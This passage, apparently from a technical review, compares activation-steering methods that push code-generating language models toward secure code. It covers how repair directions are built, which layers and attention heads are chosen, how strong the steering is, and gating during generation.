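With help from GPT-4.1, Yan and Yao labelled every pair by the size of the difference and the kind of fix. Steering with the security direction alone tended to work best where most pairs shared one kind of fix. The vulnerability rate fell by 45 points for unsafe deserialisation, where most fixes replace a dangerous function, and by 37 points for cross-site scripting, where most add a check. The kind of fix was unclear in 55% of the path traversal pairs and 60% of the certificate pairs. The rate fell by only 6 points for path traversal and rose by 2 for certificates. Code injection was an exception. Most of its pairs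 replace a function, but the rate fell by only 18 points, which Yan and Yao attribute to the variety of functions involved.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* supports the general idea, because steering worked better in its experiments when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions. Yan and Yao's evidence is more limited. It covers five classes, and the certificate flaw appeared in only 5.9% of untreated answers (three of 51 programs), which left almost nothing to reduce.

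The size of the difference between the secure and insecure versions may matter too. Classes in which more pairs involved a moderate restructuring of the program had lower vulnerability rates after steering (rank correlation −0.90). Yan and Yao suggest that a one-token edit ties the direction to that token, whereas restructured programs differ in many places, so their average retains something more abstract. But with five classes, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

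Lu and colleagues took the opposite approach and controlled almost everything. Five GPT models wrote 12,000 original programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote each into a secure and an insecure version that differ in one cryptographic choice. There are ten kinds of choice, including these:

| Choice | Secure version | Insecure version |
|---|---|---|
| Hash function | SHA-256 | SHA-1 |
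| Encryption key | Random | Fixed text in the program |
| RSA key length | 2,048 bits | 1,024 bits |
| Rounds when turning a password into a key | 100,000 | 100 |
| Source of random values | Cryptographic generator | General-purpose generator |

Every combination of language and choice has 300 original pairs. Each pair appears in four layouts, which vary whether the critical value is in a named variable or directly in the function call, and whether a helper function produces it, for a total of 48,000 pairs. Lu and colleagues average the differences over the four layouts, so each original pair contributes one vector.

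The layout mattered little. In the one example reported in detail, the TypeScript programs that choose an encryption mode, the differences from the four layouts had an average cosine of 0.988 in Llama. The kind of choice mattered much more. Across the five models, directions for the same choice in two languages had an average cosine of 0.61 to 0.69, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for two different choices in one language. Replacing a weak hash and replacing a fixed key therefore move the activations in largely separate directions, and any single direction for "secure" is a compromise between them.

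These tightly controlled pairs have two drawbacks. The models being repaired wrote none of the programs, and a direction built from changes like `SHA1` to `SHA256` could easily capture only the changed token. Lu and colleagues partly address the second problem with a pair of Python programs that differ in that way. The model's representation of the secure version lay further along CrypSteer's direction at the algorithm's name and at later lines that were identical in both programs, such as one that prints the length of the result. The model had carried information about the choice forward to those lines, although that information may have been only the algorithm's name.

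### Alternatives to the difference of means

A probe also supplies a direction. The probes that Yu and colleagues trained have two sets of weights, one for a "secure" score and one for a "vulnerable" score. The points at which the two scores tie form a flat boundary. The shortest way across it follows the difference between the two sets of weights:

v = w(secure) − w(vulnerable)

The probe's direction may be very different from the difference of means. Take an invented model with only two activations. Secure and insecure programs differ on average by 2 in the first activation and by 0.2 in the second, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. The difference of means, (2, 0.2), points almost entirely along the first activation. But the second separates secure from insecure programs more reliably, because the gap there is twice the standard deviation, while in the first the two are equal. If the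 activations vary independently and follow bell curves, the best boundary gives a direction of about (0.02, 1.00). This direction works well for detecting flaws, but a step of length 2 along it would push the second activation 20 standard deviations from its usual value.

Yan and Yao tried both directions and found the probe direction worse than the difference of means in all five classes. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same for truthfulness and instruction following. Before steering, Yan and Yao divide each number in the difference v by its standard deviation. In the invented model, this would turn (2, 0.2) into (1, 2), which moves it part of the way towards the probe's direction.

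Yu and colleagues had only about 50 to 150 training programs per class, so to limit overfitting they trained a further set of probes on compressed activations. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and they kept between 50 and 100 of these. To steer the model, they had to convert the compressed weights w′ back to full length, and they tried two formulas:

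v = (w′(secure) − w′(vulnerable)) V + M

v = (w′(secure) V + M) − (w′(vulnerable) V + M)

Here V holds the retained directions and M is the mean subtracted during compression. With the upper formula, the share of the 7B model's programs that CodeQL classified as secure fell from 76.8% to 6.3%, and the model's HumanEval score fell from 79.9% to 19.8%. The lower formula improved both. The algebra offers a simpler explanation than Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the activation space is "elaborate". Adding M back is right when restoring a program's activations but wrong when restoring a difference. M cancels in the lower formula but remains in the upper one, so every correction made with the upper formula also adds the mean to the activations.

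Yu and colleagues' most elaborate variant replaces the fixed vector with a small neural network that computes a correction from the current activations. They trained the network on the tokens that changed between the vulnerable and secure versions of each program. The training objective combines how closely the activations and the next-token probabilities each match those of the secure version with how probable the actual secure token becomes.

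All four variants add a correction only when a probe signals risk. The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Direction | 3B secure | 3B HumanEval | 7B secure | 7B HumanEval | 14B secure | 14B HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 70.2 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 87.8 | 78.9 |
| Difference of means | 84.7 | 73.9 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 80.2 |
| Probe boundary | 83.3 | 74.5 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 78.9 |
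| Probe boundary, compressed | 85.0 | 73.3 | 82.9 | 82.0 | 88.3 | 78.3 |
| Trained network | 84.9 | 70.8 | 85.7 | 81.2 | 88.0 | 82.0 |

On the 7B model, every variant raised the secure share by 6 to 9 points. On the other two models the share barely changed, and a different variant did best each time. The network's lead on the 7B model is 1.4 points, which is small given the additional training. The probe boundary did about as well here as the difference of means, contrary to what Yan and Yao found. The probe that decides when to intervene may limit the damage from a poor direction, and Yu and colleagues also add the correction at a different place in the model.

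### Giving every pair the same weight

Pairs whose activations lie far apart have more influence on a plain average. In an invented example, again for a model with two activations, three pairs have the differences (4, 0), (0.4, 0.3) and (0, 0.5). Their average is (1.47, 0.27), or (0.98, 0.18) when scaled to length 1, which is almost the direction of (4, 0) alone. Its cosine with (0, 0.5) is only 0.18, so steering along it would do little for that kind of repair.

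Scaling each difference to length 1 before averaging gives (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), whose average points along (0.75, 0.66). The average's cosine with the original difference (0, 0.5) rises to 0.66, while its cosine with the original difference (4, 0) drops from 0.98 to 0.75.

Real differences vary more in length than those in the example, which differ by a factor of eight. Lu and colleagues averaged the lengths of the differences within each of their 40 combinations of language and cryptographic choice, and the longest average was 14 to 22 times the shortest, depending on the model.

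CrypSteer therefore scales every difference to length 1. It then replaces the average with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors. If u₁ to u_N are the scaled differences, the method looks for the vector v of length 1 that makes

[(u₁ · v)² + (u₂ · v)² + … + (u_N · v)²] / N

as large as possible. Each term is a squared cosine, so v is the line that lies closest to the pairs as a whole. In the invented example it is (0.8, 0.6), whose cosines with the three pairs are 0.8, 1 and 0.6. Further components come from repeating the search at right angles to those already found.

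Squaring removes the sign, so a pair that points the wrong way counts as much as one that points the right way. To recover the sign, Lu and colleagues take the first ten components in both orientations, which gives 20 candidates. For each candidate, they count how many of the ten kinds of choice have a positive average cosine with it, and they keep the candidate with the highest count. If several tie, they keep the one that does best on its worst kind of choice. The selected candidate was the first component in four models and the second in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the strongest pattern in the repairs was evidently not the one most repairs shared.

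Lu and colleagues then tested each step by steering the five models, which have 7 to 16 billion parameters, and counting the outputs that were both secure in the targeted choice and structurally valid. A program is structurally valid if it compiles, uses real library functions and connects the required operations. This is a weaker standard than passing unit tests, but the researchers judged unit tests impractical because the programs had no common inputs and outputs.

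Steering along the plain average raised this rate by 0.8 to 6.9 points over the unsteered models. Scaling the differences before averaging them added another 0.6 to 2.9 points. Using singular value decomposition instead of averaging the scaled differences changed the rate by about one point or less in either direction, and none of those changes was statistically significant. Scaling takes little compute and seems worth doing, but there is little reason to prefer the decomposition.

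In the same tests, Lu and colleagues also built directions from closely matched pairs, one for each language and kind of choice, using only the 300 originals for that combination. Surprisingly, for the choice of random-number generator, these specialised directions made all five models less secure than no steering, while CrypSteer's shared direction made all five more secure. Lu and colleagues suggest that the difference within each pair captures the context as well as the security change, and that averaging over varied repairs dilutes the context. The shared direction also helped with kinds of choice left out when building it, though usually a little less.

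### Comparing SCS-Code, Surgical Repair and CrypSteer

Each method was tested on its own models and tasks, so the published results do not show which pairs give the best direction. Lu and colleagues compared SCS-Code, Surgical Repair and CrypSteer on the same 200 cryptographic prompts, with 30 attempts per prompt, using the same layer of each model and the same steering strength. For SCS-Code, they turned their own 48,000 pairs into (A) and (B) questions. For Surgical Repair, they wrote 144 pairs of instructions about cryptographic tasks. For each method and model, they averaged the differences within pairs into one direction. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were secure, followed by the percentage that were both secure and structurally valid.

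| Model | No steering | SCS-Code | Surgical Repair | CrypSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1 / 47.5 | 75.5 / 58.5 | 66.6 / 50.6 | 77.1 / 57.2 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.3 / 21.3 | 51.5 / 25.0 | 51.2 / 23.8 | 56.7 / 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2 / 44.8 | 63.2 / 50.1 | 60.3 / 45.1 | 67.0 / 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2 / 50.6 | 65.4 / 51.4 | 64.4 / 51.0 | 69.5 / 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9 / 55.8 | 62.2 / 55.0 | 63.4 / 56.6 | 68.7 / 60.9 |

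CrypSteer gave the highest share of secure outputs in every model. Its advantage over SCS-Code was smaller when outputs also had to be valid programs. CrypSteer produced a significantly higher share of secure and valid outputs than SCS-Code only in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and SCS-Code was slightly ahead in Llama. CrypSteer's share of secure and valid outputs was significantly higher than Surgical Repair's in three of the five models. Directions from code thus did better than directions from instructions in most cases, though Surgical Repair did better than SCS-Code in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

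Testing every method under the same conditions did not make the comparison neutral. Lu and colleagues adapted the rival methods to their own data without tuning them, and they acknowledge that each might do better with its own layer and strength. They chose the shared layer by training probes on activations averaged over whole programs, which is also how CrypSteer builds its direction. Surgical Repair normally uses a separate direction for each vulnerability type, but here it used one for all ten kinds of choice. SCS-Code normally adds its vector both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes, but Lu and colleagues added it only from the last token of the prompt onward.

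The results for Llama suggest that the layer may matter. SCS-Code had the best joint rate only in Llama, where the shared layer was 14. Wendlinger and colleagues had found their vector most effective in that model at layers 13 to 15.

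## Choosing the layers and attention heads to change

Researchers can compute a repair direction at any layer or attention head of a model, so they have to decide where to add it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 1,024 heads. Some researchers choose the place where a probe separates secure from insecure code most accurately. Others run a causal test, which removes or replaces part of the computation and measures how the output changes. Others try steering in many places and keep the one that works best. These methods often lead to different choices.

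### Probes and trial steering

To find a layer for CrypSteer, Lu and colleagues trained probes at every layer on programs with secure and insecure cryptographic choices. Each time they left out one of the ten kinds of choice, or one of the four languages, and tested the probe on the group it had not seen. They scored each layer as

score = ½ (mean AUC over the 10 left-out choices) + ½ (mean AUC over the 4 left-out languages)

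and kept the layer with the highest score. This was layer 14 in Llama, and in the other four models it also lay in the middle or upper middle. Leaving out whole groups guards against probes that only recognise particular tokens, since a probe that had merely learned to spot `SHA1` would fail on programs that differ in the length of a key.

Yan and Yao trained a separate probe for each vulnerability class on every layer of Llama and on the 128 numbers that each attention head computes. The best layer probes classified 71% to 87% of unseen answers correctly, depending on the class. The accuracy of the head probes varied much more between classes. For improper certificate validation, the probes for 960 of the 1,024 heads were right at least 65% of the time. For path traversal, no head probe reached 65%, although the layer probe worked. The signal for path traversal may therefore be spread thinly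 over many heads or come from the MLPs, which the head probes do not cover.

Wendlinger and colleagues used trial steering on their questions about programs (A) and (B). They added the repair direction at one layer at a time and counted how often Llama switched from the insecure program to the secure one, then subtracted the direction and counted switches the other way. Layers 13 to 15 changed a significant share of the choices, while early and late layers made almost no difference. Subtracting the direction changed more choices than adding it, so the model was easier to push towards insecure code than away from it. Most of their six models responded most strongly at layer 12 or 13, and StarCoder2 at layer 15.

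Trial steering has the advantage of testing the intervention itself. In this trial, however, the model only had to choose between two finished programs by picking a letter. For code generation, Wendlinger and colleagues used the layer that worked best in the trial, which assumes that the same layer is also best for writing a program.

### Removing one head at a time

The causal test in DuoSteer is head knockout. Yan and Yao start from a prompt with a secure and a vulnerable answer to it. They feed each answer to the model token by token and record the probability that the model gives to each token that comes next. The model writes nothing of its own in this procedure, known as teacher forcing. An answer with T tokens receives the average score

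L = [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token T)] / T

and the model's preference for the secure answer is the margin

δ = L(secure answer) − L(vulnerable answer)

Next they set the output of one head to zero at every token of the answer, leave the rest of the model alone, and compute the margin again. The causal effect of the head is the average change over all pairs:

Δ = mean of (δ with the head at zero − δ with the model intact)

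If Δ is negative, zeroing the head shifted the model away from the secure answer, so the head had been promoting secure code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model scores the secure answer at −0.50 and the vulnerable one at −0.40, a margin of −0.10. Zeroing one head changes the scores to −0.62 and −0.44. The margin drops to −0.18, so Δ is −0.08 and the head promotes secure code. Zeroing a different head instead gives −0.48 and −0.52. The margin rises to +0.04, so Δ is +0.14 and that head promotes vulnerable code.

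For each of their five classes, Yan and Yao ran this test on the 256 heads with the most accurate probes. They ranked the heads by causal effect and steered the top 16 to 128.

A head's probe rank was almost uncorrelated with its causal effect. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was between −0.072 and +0.023 in the five classes. The most influential head in each class ranked between 64th and 249th of 256 by probe, so steering only the 32 heads with the best probes would have missed it in every class. In all five classes, steering heads chosen by causal effect led to a lower vulnerability rate in generated code than steering heads chosen by probe rank. For certificate validation, however, both methods raised the rate, from 5.9% to 7.8% with heads chosen by causal effect and to 9.8% with those chosen by probe rank.

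The correlation may still understate the connection between a head's probe accuracy and the size of its effect, because Yan and Yao computed it with the signed value of Δ. If heads with accurate probes had large effects, but some promoted secure code and others vulnerable code, their effects would cancel and leave a correlation near zero. The probe ranking was also partly noise for some vulnerability classes. When no head reaches 65% accuracy, as with path traversal, chance variation in the validation data can move a head far up or down the ranking.

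This result weakens the case for testing only 256 heads. If probe rank is unrelated to influence, the most influential of all 1,024 heads has only a one-in-four chance of being among those tested. The 768 untested heads may well include better places to steer.

Because L averages over tokens, it can also understate the importance of heads that affect security. A vulnerability often depends on one or two tokens, and in a 200-token answer a large change of 1 in the log probability of a single token moves L by only 0.005. A head that slightly affects the style of every line can therefore rank above a head that matters only where the model chooses between a question mark and a quotation mark.

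### Readable signals that do not affect the output

A probe can use any difference between the activations for secure and vulnerable programs, but the model's later layers may respond to only some differences. For example, a head might output (0, 3) for secure programs and (0, −3) for vulnerable ones, while later layers use only the first number. A probe on this head would classify every program correctly, but zeroing the head would not change the model's output.

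A head can also affect whether the model writes secure code without containing any information about whether the code so far is secure. Suppose another head outputs (2, 0) in every program, and the later layers respond by making a question mark more likely. A probe on this head would do no better than guessing, because the output is always the same. But zeroing the output would make the parameterised query less likely and reduce the margin, so steering this head could be effective.

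Yan and Yao's probes may also miss a head that is active only at the decisive token, because they read each head's average output over the whole answer. A probe can succeed on a head that carries the same information as several others, even though removing that head alone has little effect.

### The dispute over depth

The studies also disagree about which layers matter. Three of them examined the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and placed the best layers about a third to a half of the way through it. Sandoval instead places the failure at the final layer and argues that the security signal has no effect before it.

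| Study | How the researchers compared layers | Where the signal or effect was strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and Yao | Probes on the average over an answer | Layers 9–11 of 32 for four classes, the last layer for certificate validation |
| Lu and colleagues | Probes tested on left-out groups | Layer 14 of 32 in Llama |
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Trial steering on (A) and (B) questions | Layers 13–15 of 32 in Llama |
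| Melo and colleagues | Probes on the average over a C program | Layer 7 to layer 27, depending on the model |
| Huang and colleagues | Probes on Seed-Coder-8B | Intermediate to upper layers, weaker towards the end |
| Sandoval | Tracing the signal through the network | Present early, decisive only at the final layer |

The spread from layer 9 to layer 15 in Llama is probably not a serious conflict. Melo and colleagues tested seven layers in each of eight models, after removing the effect of program length. The best and worst of the seven differed by only 0.04 to 0.07 in AUC, and each value was uncertain by almost 0.02 in either direction, so small differences in the data can change which layer scores best. In StarCoder2-7B, their probes did best at layer 7 (0.644) but almost as well at layer 15 (0.634), where Wendlinger and colleagues found steering most effective. Lu and colleagues found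 that the relationships between their 40 repair directions were nearly the same at the selected layer as at the layers next to it (similarity 0.993 to 0.998). Choosing a layer one or two away from the best should therefore make little difference.

The contrasts may explain some of the remaining spread. Wendlinger and colleagues recorded the activations at the letter (A) or (B). Attention heads take several layers to move information about the two programs to that letter, so it can't appear there earlier. Yan and Yao's probes may have peaked a little earlier because averages over a whole program already include the activations at the code's own tokens.

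Differences between vulnerability classes are harder to assess. The last layer came out best for only one of Yan and Yao's classes, certificate validation. But nearly every head had a fairly accurate probe for that class, so the last layer's lead may mean little. Their classes did not include SQL injection, one of the two flaws Sandoval mentions, so his result could be right for SQL injection and theirs for the other classes.

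The clearest evidence about the final layers comes from Melo and colleagues' tests on C programs. The direction from fixed to flawed programs was almost identical at every layer they compared between 3 and 23, with an average cosine of 0.993. At layer 27, the last layer of the 7B Qwen models, its cosine with the earlier directions fell to about 0, and the share of pairs it ranked correctly fell from 87–88% to 70%. It is a little suspicious that the direction hardly changed over twenty layers. Melo and colleagues computed it from raw activations, so a few values in the residual stream that are much larger than the rest could have dominated it at every layer. The drop at layer 27 is still consistent with what Huang and colleagues found.

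### Why the signal may fade before the end

Huang and colleagues explain the fading by the final layer's role in predicting the next token. If that token is a closing bracket, for example, the final activations need to encode the bracket, and whether a query three lines earlier was safe no longer matters. The evidence in *DeepGuard* is a plot of the probe's confidence at each layer of one model, and confidence is a less strict measure than accuracy on unseen programs. The explanation would not cover every case, since Yu and colleagues' probes worked best at the last layer. Their prompts included labelled examples of secure and vulnerable code, so the last layer may have been close to producing a verdict on whether the code was secure.

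DeepGuard itself is a fine-tuning method that draws on several layers at once. Huang and colleagues argue that earlier methods such as SVEN train on signals from the final layer only, where the security information is hardest to find. For each token, DeepGuard takes the activations h₁ to h_N from the top N layers and combines them as

h = w₁Vh₁ + w₂Vh₂ + … + w_NVh_N

where V is a trained matrix and the weights w add up to 1. A small attention module sets the weights, so layers that are more informative for a given token can count for more. A classifier then scores each token between 0 and 1. If s is the average score of a program, training reduces

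loss = max(0, margin − (s(secure) − s(vulnerable)))

until the secure version of each pair scores higher than the vulnerable version by at least the margin. Two further terms in the training objective keep the model fluent and close to its original behaviour.

On Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, DeepGuard raised secure-pass@1 from 69.6% to 80.8%, while SVEN reached 70.5%. Across five models, DeepGuard's relative improvement over SVEN averaged 11.9%. These results fit the idea that upper layers other than the last one contain useful information. But they are weaker evidence about which layers matter than they appear, because DeepGuard also differs from SVEN in its training objective, the weights it trains and an adjustment it makes during generation.

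### What the logit lens can miss

Sandoval's claim that the signal is inert in the middle layers has a possible explanation in the way researchers often trace signals through a model. After the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a score,

score(token) = u(token) · r

where r is the residual stream, after a rescaling step, and u(token) is a fixed list of numbers for that token. The logit lens applies this formula to the stream at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. If the question mark does not outscore the quotation mark at layer 14, the lens gives no sign that the model is heading for a parameterised query.

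A layer may hold the information in a form that only later layers convert into token scores. Suppose a model has two activations, with u = (1, 0) for the question mark and u = (−1, 0) for the quotation mark. At a middle layer the stream is (0, 5), and the lens gives both tokens a score of 0. A later layer then adds twice the second number to the first, which gives (10, 5), so the question mark scores 10 and the quotation mark scores −10. The second number determined the outcome but did not affect the lens scores at the middle layer.

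*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) documents this in real models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It studied directions that make a model perform a given task, computed as differences of means. In 14 cases, a direction steered the model although the logit lens could not read it. Training a simple translator for each layer, to convert its activations into the form the last layer uses, made only one of the 14 readable. A small non-linear probe could read five of the ten cases it was tried on.

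Sandoval does not name the tool behind his claim, so the logit lens is only a possible explanation. In trial steering by Wendlinger and colleagues, changes at layers 13 to 15 altered Llama's choices, which suggests that its middle layers can affect the output. Both results could hold if the model's own signal in the middle layers is too weak to affect the output until researchers amplify it.

### The Phi-1.5 experiment and repairs at the last layer

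A small 2025 study posted on the forum LessWrong, *a steering vector for sql injection vulnerabilities in phi 1*, seems to support the final-layer account. It used a causal test called activation patching on Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers. The researcher took eight pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair leading towards safe database queries and the other towards injectable ones. He saved the residual stream at the safe prompt's last token, then ran the unsafe prompt and replaced the stream at its last token with the saved one, one layer at a time. He measured how far this shifted the next-token probabilities from text typical of injection, such as `+` and a quotation mark, towards `?` and `%s`. The last layers had by far the most influence.

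This outcome largely follows from the method. The model predicts the next token only from the final stream at the last position, so replacing that stream with the safe one must fully reproduce the safe prediction, for any model and any behaviour. After a replacement at an earlier layer, the remaining attention heads can still bring in the insecure pattern from earlier tokens of the prompt. The result therefore shows that Phi-1.5 continues to use the prompt until late in its computation, but it does not show that security fails in the last layers.

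Steering at the last layer raised the share of safe completions from 33% to 83% on 18 test prompts. The researcher tried steering only at the last three layers, so the study cannot show whether a middle layer would have done better.

Changes at the last layer are also probably crude, because adding a fixed vector v to the stream there changes each token's score by about u(token) · v, whatever the program is doing. The result is a fixed bias toward certain tokens. Huang and colleagues' DeepGuard adds such a bias directly to the token scores at every step of generation, though it scales the bias by how risky the prompt looks. A bias toward question marks may be enough to prevent many SQL injections, but when the Phi-1.5 researcher doubled the steering strength at the last layer, the model wrote a query that repeated `AND?` over and over. A vector added in a middle layer passes through the remaining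 layers, which can combine it with the context, so it may produce a missing check that no single token represents.

Current evidence favors the middle layers for a general repair, but it is indirect because Wendlinger and colleagues, Yan and Yao, and Lu and colleagues all chose a layer before generating the code they scored. An experiment that steered one model at every layer and measured the joint rate of the resulting programs would give more direct evidence.

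### Interactions between heads

Single-head tests can also miss heads that supply the same information, as Yan and Yao acknowledge. If two heads both bring forward the fact that `email` came from a web request, zeroing either one changes little because the other still supplies it, so both rank near the bottom. Zeroing both together might make the model far more likely to write the injectable query. Testing every pair of heads in Llama would take 523,776 knockouts instead of 1,024, and larger groups are impractical to test without narrowing the search.

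Setting a head's output to zero is also artificial, since the head may never output zero in normal use, and part of Δ may reflect general disruption. Yan and Yao suggest replacing a head's output with the one it produces for the other answer in the pair, and tracing how its output reaches later heads. They did not test MLPs, where some of the security computation may happen.

These gaps matter most for path traversal. The layer probe could separate secure from vulnerable answers, but no single head could, and steering the causally ranked heads barely reduced the vulnerability rate. Interactions between heads might explain some of this, but probably not all of it, because steering the entire residual stream at the best probe layer, which requires no choice of heads, did not help much either.

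## Applying the repair during generation without breaking the code

Steering itself is a single addition. At the chosen layer or attention head, the software that runs the model computes, for one token after another,

new activation = old activation + α × v

where v is the repair direction and α the steering strength. The addition takes almost no computing time. The trouble is that the activations also hold everything else the model needs to finish the program, such as the names of its variables and the brackets it has yet to close. A push strong enough to change a database query can disturb these too. Researchers therefore have to decide how hard to push, at which tokens, for how long, and whether to push at all when the code looks safe.

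### How hard to push

A strength of 1 means different things in different methods, because researchers scale v differently. Wendlinger and colleagues leave v at its natural length, so α = 1 shifts the activations by exactly the average gap between their secure and insecure examples. Lu and colleagues scale v to length 1 and multiply it by a number σ, which measures how widely programs spread around their average activations:

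σ = √(variance of the 1st number + variance of the 2nd number + …)

A step of 1σ along v may be much larger than the usual variation between programs in that direction, because σ combines the variation across all 4,096 dimensions of Llama's residual stream. If activations varied equally in every direction, their standard deviation along v would be only σ/64, and a 1σ step would be 64 times as long. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the multiple could be a good deal smaller. The length of a 1σ step also differs between models, from 1.45 in Llama to 17.58 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

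Yan and Yao divide each number in v by its standard deviation and describe a strength of α as a move of about α standard deviations, but their formula as printed does not do this. In the invented model from earlier, the division gave a step of (1, 2) and the standard deviations were 2 and 0.1, so the step moves the first activation by half a standard deviation and the second by 20. A strength of 3 in DuoSteer can therefore move activations by different numbers of standard deviations in different heads, and researchers have to find a workable value by trial.

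Wendlinger and colleagues' trial on Llama-3.1-8B with the CodeGuard+ benchmark gave these percentages:

| Strength | pass@1 | Security ratio | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2 | 65.2 | 49.3 |
| 1 | 78.8 | 66.5 | 52.9 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 74.3 | 67.4 | 48.4 |

The security ratio rises up to a strength of 3. The joint rate peaks at 1 and falls below that of the untreated model at 3, so tuning the strength on the security ratio alone would select the worst of the four settings for a developer.

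Lu and colleagues found much the same pattern with CrypSteer. They tried strengths of 0.5σ, 1σ and 2σ on the prompts from their comparison of methods. At 1σ, the strength they used for that comparison, steering raised the share of outputs that were both secure and structurally valid in all five models, even though the share of valid programs fell by 1.7 to 3.2 points in every model except CodeGemma. At 2σ fewer programs were valid, and the share that were both secure and valid was lower than at 1σ in four of the five models. Because they tested only three strengths, the best value for a particular model could lie anywhere between 0.5σ and 2σ.

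This kind of disturbance can easily break code, since one misplaced bracket can stop a program from running. In early trials, Wendlinger and colleagues found that steering could make a model repeat tokens, and they often had to sample at a higher temperature to counter this. They had therefore expected steering to fail for code. At moderate strength, however, the disturbance is small. Llama's secure-pass@1 was 49.7% without steering, 49.0% with random vectors of the same length as theirs, and 52.9% with their actual vector. The model could evidently tolerate a change of that size in an arbitrary direction, and the gain came from the vector's direction.

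The strength can also be negative, which reverses the repair direction and generally makes the code less secure. Lu and colleagues flag this as a risk of misuse, as do Yan and Yao.

### Which tokens to change, and for how long

SCS-Code steers the whole prompt as well as the answer, whereas CrypSteer starts at the prompt's last token. Steering the earlier prompt tokens adds αv to their streams, which attention heads in later layers then read.

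Suppose an attention head above the steered layer averages equally over the last ten tokens. If the software has steered only one of them, the head copies a tenth of αv to the current token. Nine tokens later it copies all of αv, on top of the αv added there directly. The effect of a constant steering strength therefore grows over the opening lines of a program. Steering the prompt as well gives the full effect from the first generated token, which is why Wendlinger and colleagues do it. This might help most with missing checks, if Sternfeld and colleagues are right that a model determines, before it starts writing, whether a function will check its input.

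Yu and colleagues worried about the opposite problem, that the correction builds up over a long answer until the text loses its meaning. They multiply it by a factor that shrinks exponentially with t, the number of tokens the model has already written. Such a factor has the form

α(t) = e^(−t/τ)

where τ controls how fast the correction fades. With an invented τ of 50, the first token gets the full correction, the 51st gets 37% of it and the 201st gets 2%. This protects the later part of a program, but it also leaves that part almost without repair. In the unsubscribe task the dangerous query comes within a few lines, so the fading would do little harm. In a file that builds its first query a hundred lines down, the correction would have all but vanished by then.

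On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fading raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 69.6% to 82.0%, while the security ratio fell slightly, from 85.8% to 84.3%. It is less clear that pass@1 is lower without fading because the correction accumulates. Yu and colleagues got their best results at the last layer, and a vector added after that layer's attention heads doesn't change the internal representations that later tokens read. The correction could then build up only through the text, as each altered token becomes part of the model's input.

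### Correcting only when the code looks risky

Much of a program has nothing to do with security. Yu and colleagues therefore add gating, which applies a correction only when a probe signals risk. They call the method a Mixture of Corrections. Before generation they train one probe for each of the nine vulnerability classes in SVEN's data and build one correction vector for each class, using any of the four constructions described earlier. For every new token, the algorithm then works as follows:

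1. Run the model on the text so far and read the activations s at the chosen layer.
2. Pass s to the probe for one vulnerability class, which computes a "secure" score and a "vulnerable" score.
3. If the "vulnerable" score is higher, add that class's correction, multiplied by α(t), to s.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other eight classes, starting each time from the s that the previous step left behind.
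5. Let the model choose its next token from the final s.

In the unsubscribe task, the probe for SQL injection should signal risk around `WHERE email =`, and its correction should make the question mark more likely. While the model writes the import lines, no probe should fire and the model should run as usual. Gating the correction this way is especially useful at the last layer, where an ungated correction would bias the model towards the same tokens in every context.

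Yu and colleagues tested the two safeguards separately on the 7B model, with the correction taken from the probe's boundary:

| Correction | Security ratio | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Gating and fading | 84.3 | 82.0 |
| Fading without gating | 81.7 | 77.0 |
| Gating without fading | 85.8 | 69.6 |

Gating improved both correctness and security. The gain in correctness is to be expected, since gating leaves more of the program alone. The gain in security is more surprising, because without gating every correction is active all the time. One possible reason is that the nine vectors partly cancel when added together, which Yu and colleagues suspect happened in another of their experiments.

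Yu and colleagues report headline gains of 8.9% in the security ratio and 2.1% in HumanEval pass@1, but these are percentage-point differences from two variants of the method. The trained network raised the security ratio by 8.9 points and HumanEval pass@1 by 1.3, while the probe boundary raised them by 7.5 and 2.1. On HumanEval, 2.1 points is between three and four exercises. They measured security on other prompts, so these figures don't show how often the same code is both secure and correct.

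It is also doubtful how selective the gate is. In the earlier tests, the 7B model's probes misjudged between a fifth and a third of the programs. Suppose that each of the nine probes wrongly flags 20% of secure code and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them fires on a secure stretch of code is then

1 − 0.8⁹ = 87%

The errors surely overlap, so the real figure will be lower. Still, the gate may be open much of the time. The probes were also trained on finished programs but are applied to unfinished ones during generation. False alarms evidently did not do much harm on HumanEval, where most exercises have little to do with security. Running every probe at every token slows generation, although the probes could run in parallel.

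THEA, the tool presented in *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming*, is another conditional method, but it goes after the harmful pattern instead of strengthening the secure one. It first identifies representations inside the model that contribute to vulnerable code. Lu and colleagues describe these as features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

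a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions d and the offset b are fixed, and most f values are zero for any given token. Suppose f₂ is above zero mainly when the model is about to write a query vulnerable to injection. Software can monitor f₂ during generation and weaken it whenever it is active, for example by subtracting f₂d₂ from the activations. This subtraction changes nothing when f₂ is zero, so no separate rule is needed to decide when to apply it. THEA works this way, intercepting and modifying harmful representations when the model uses them.

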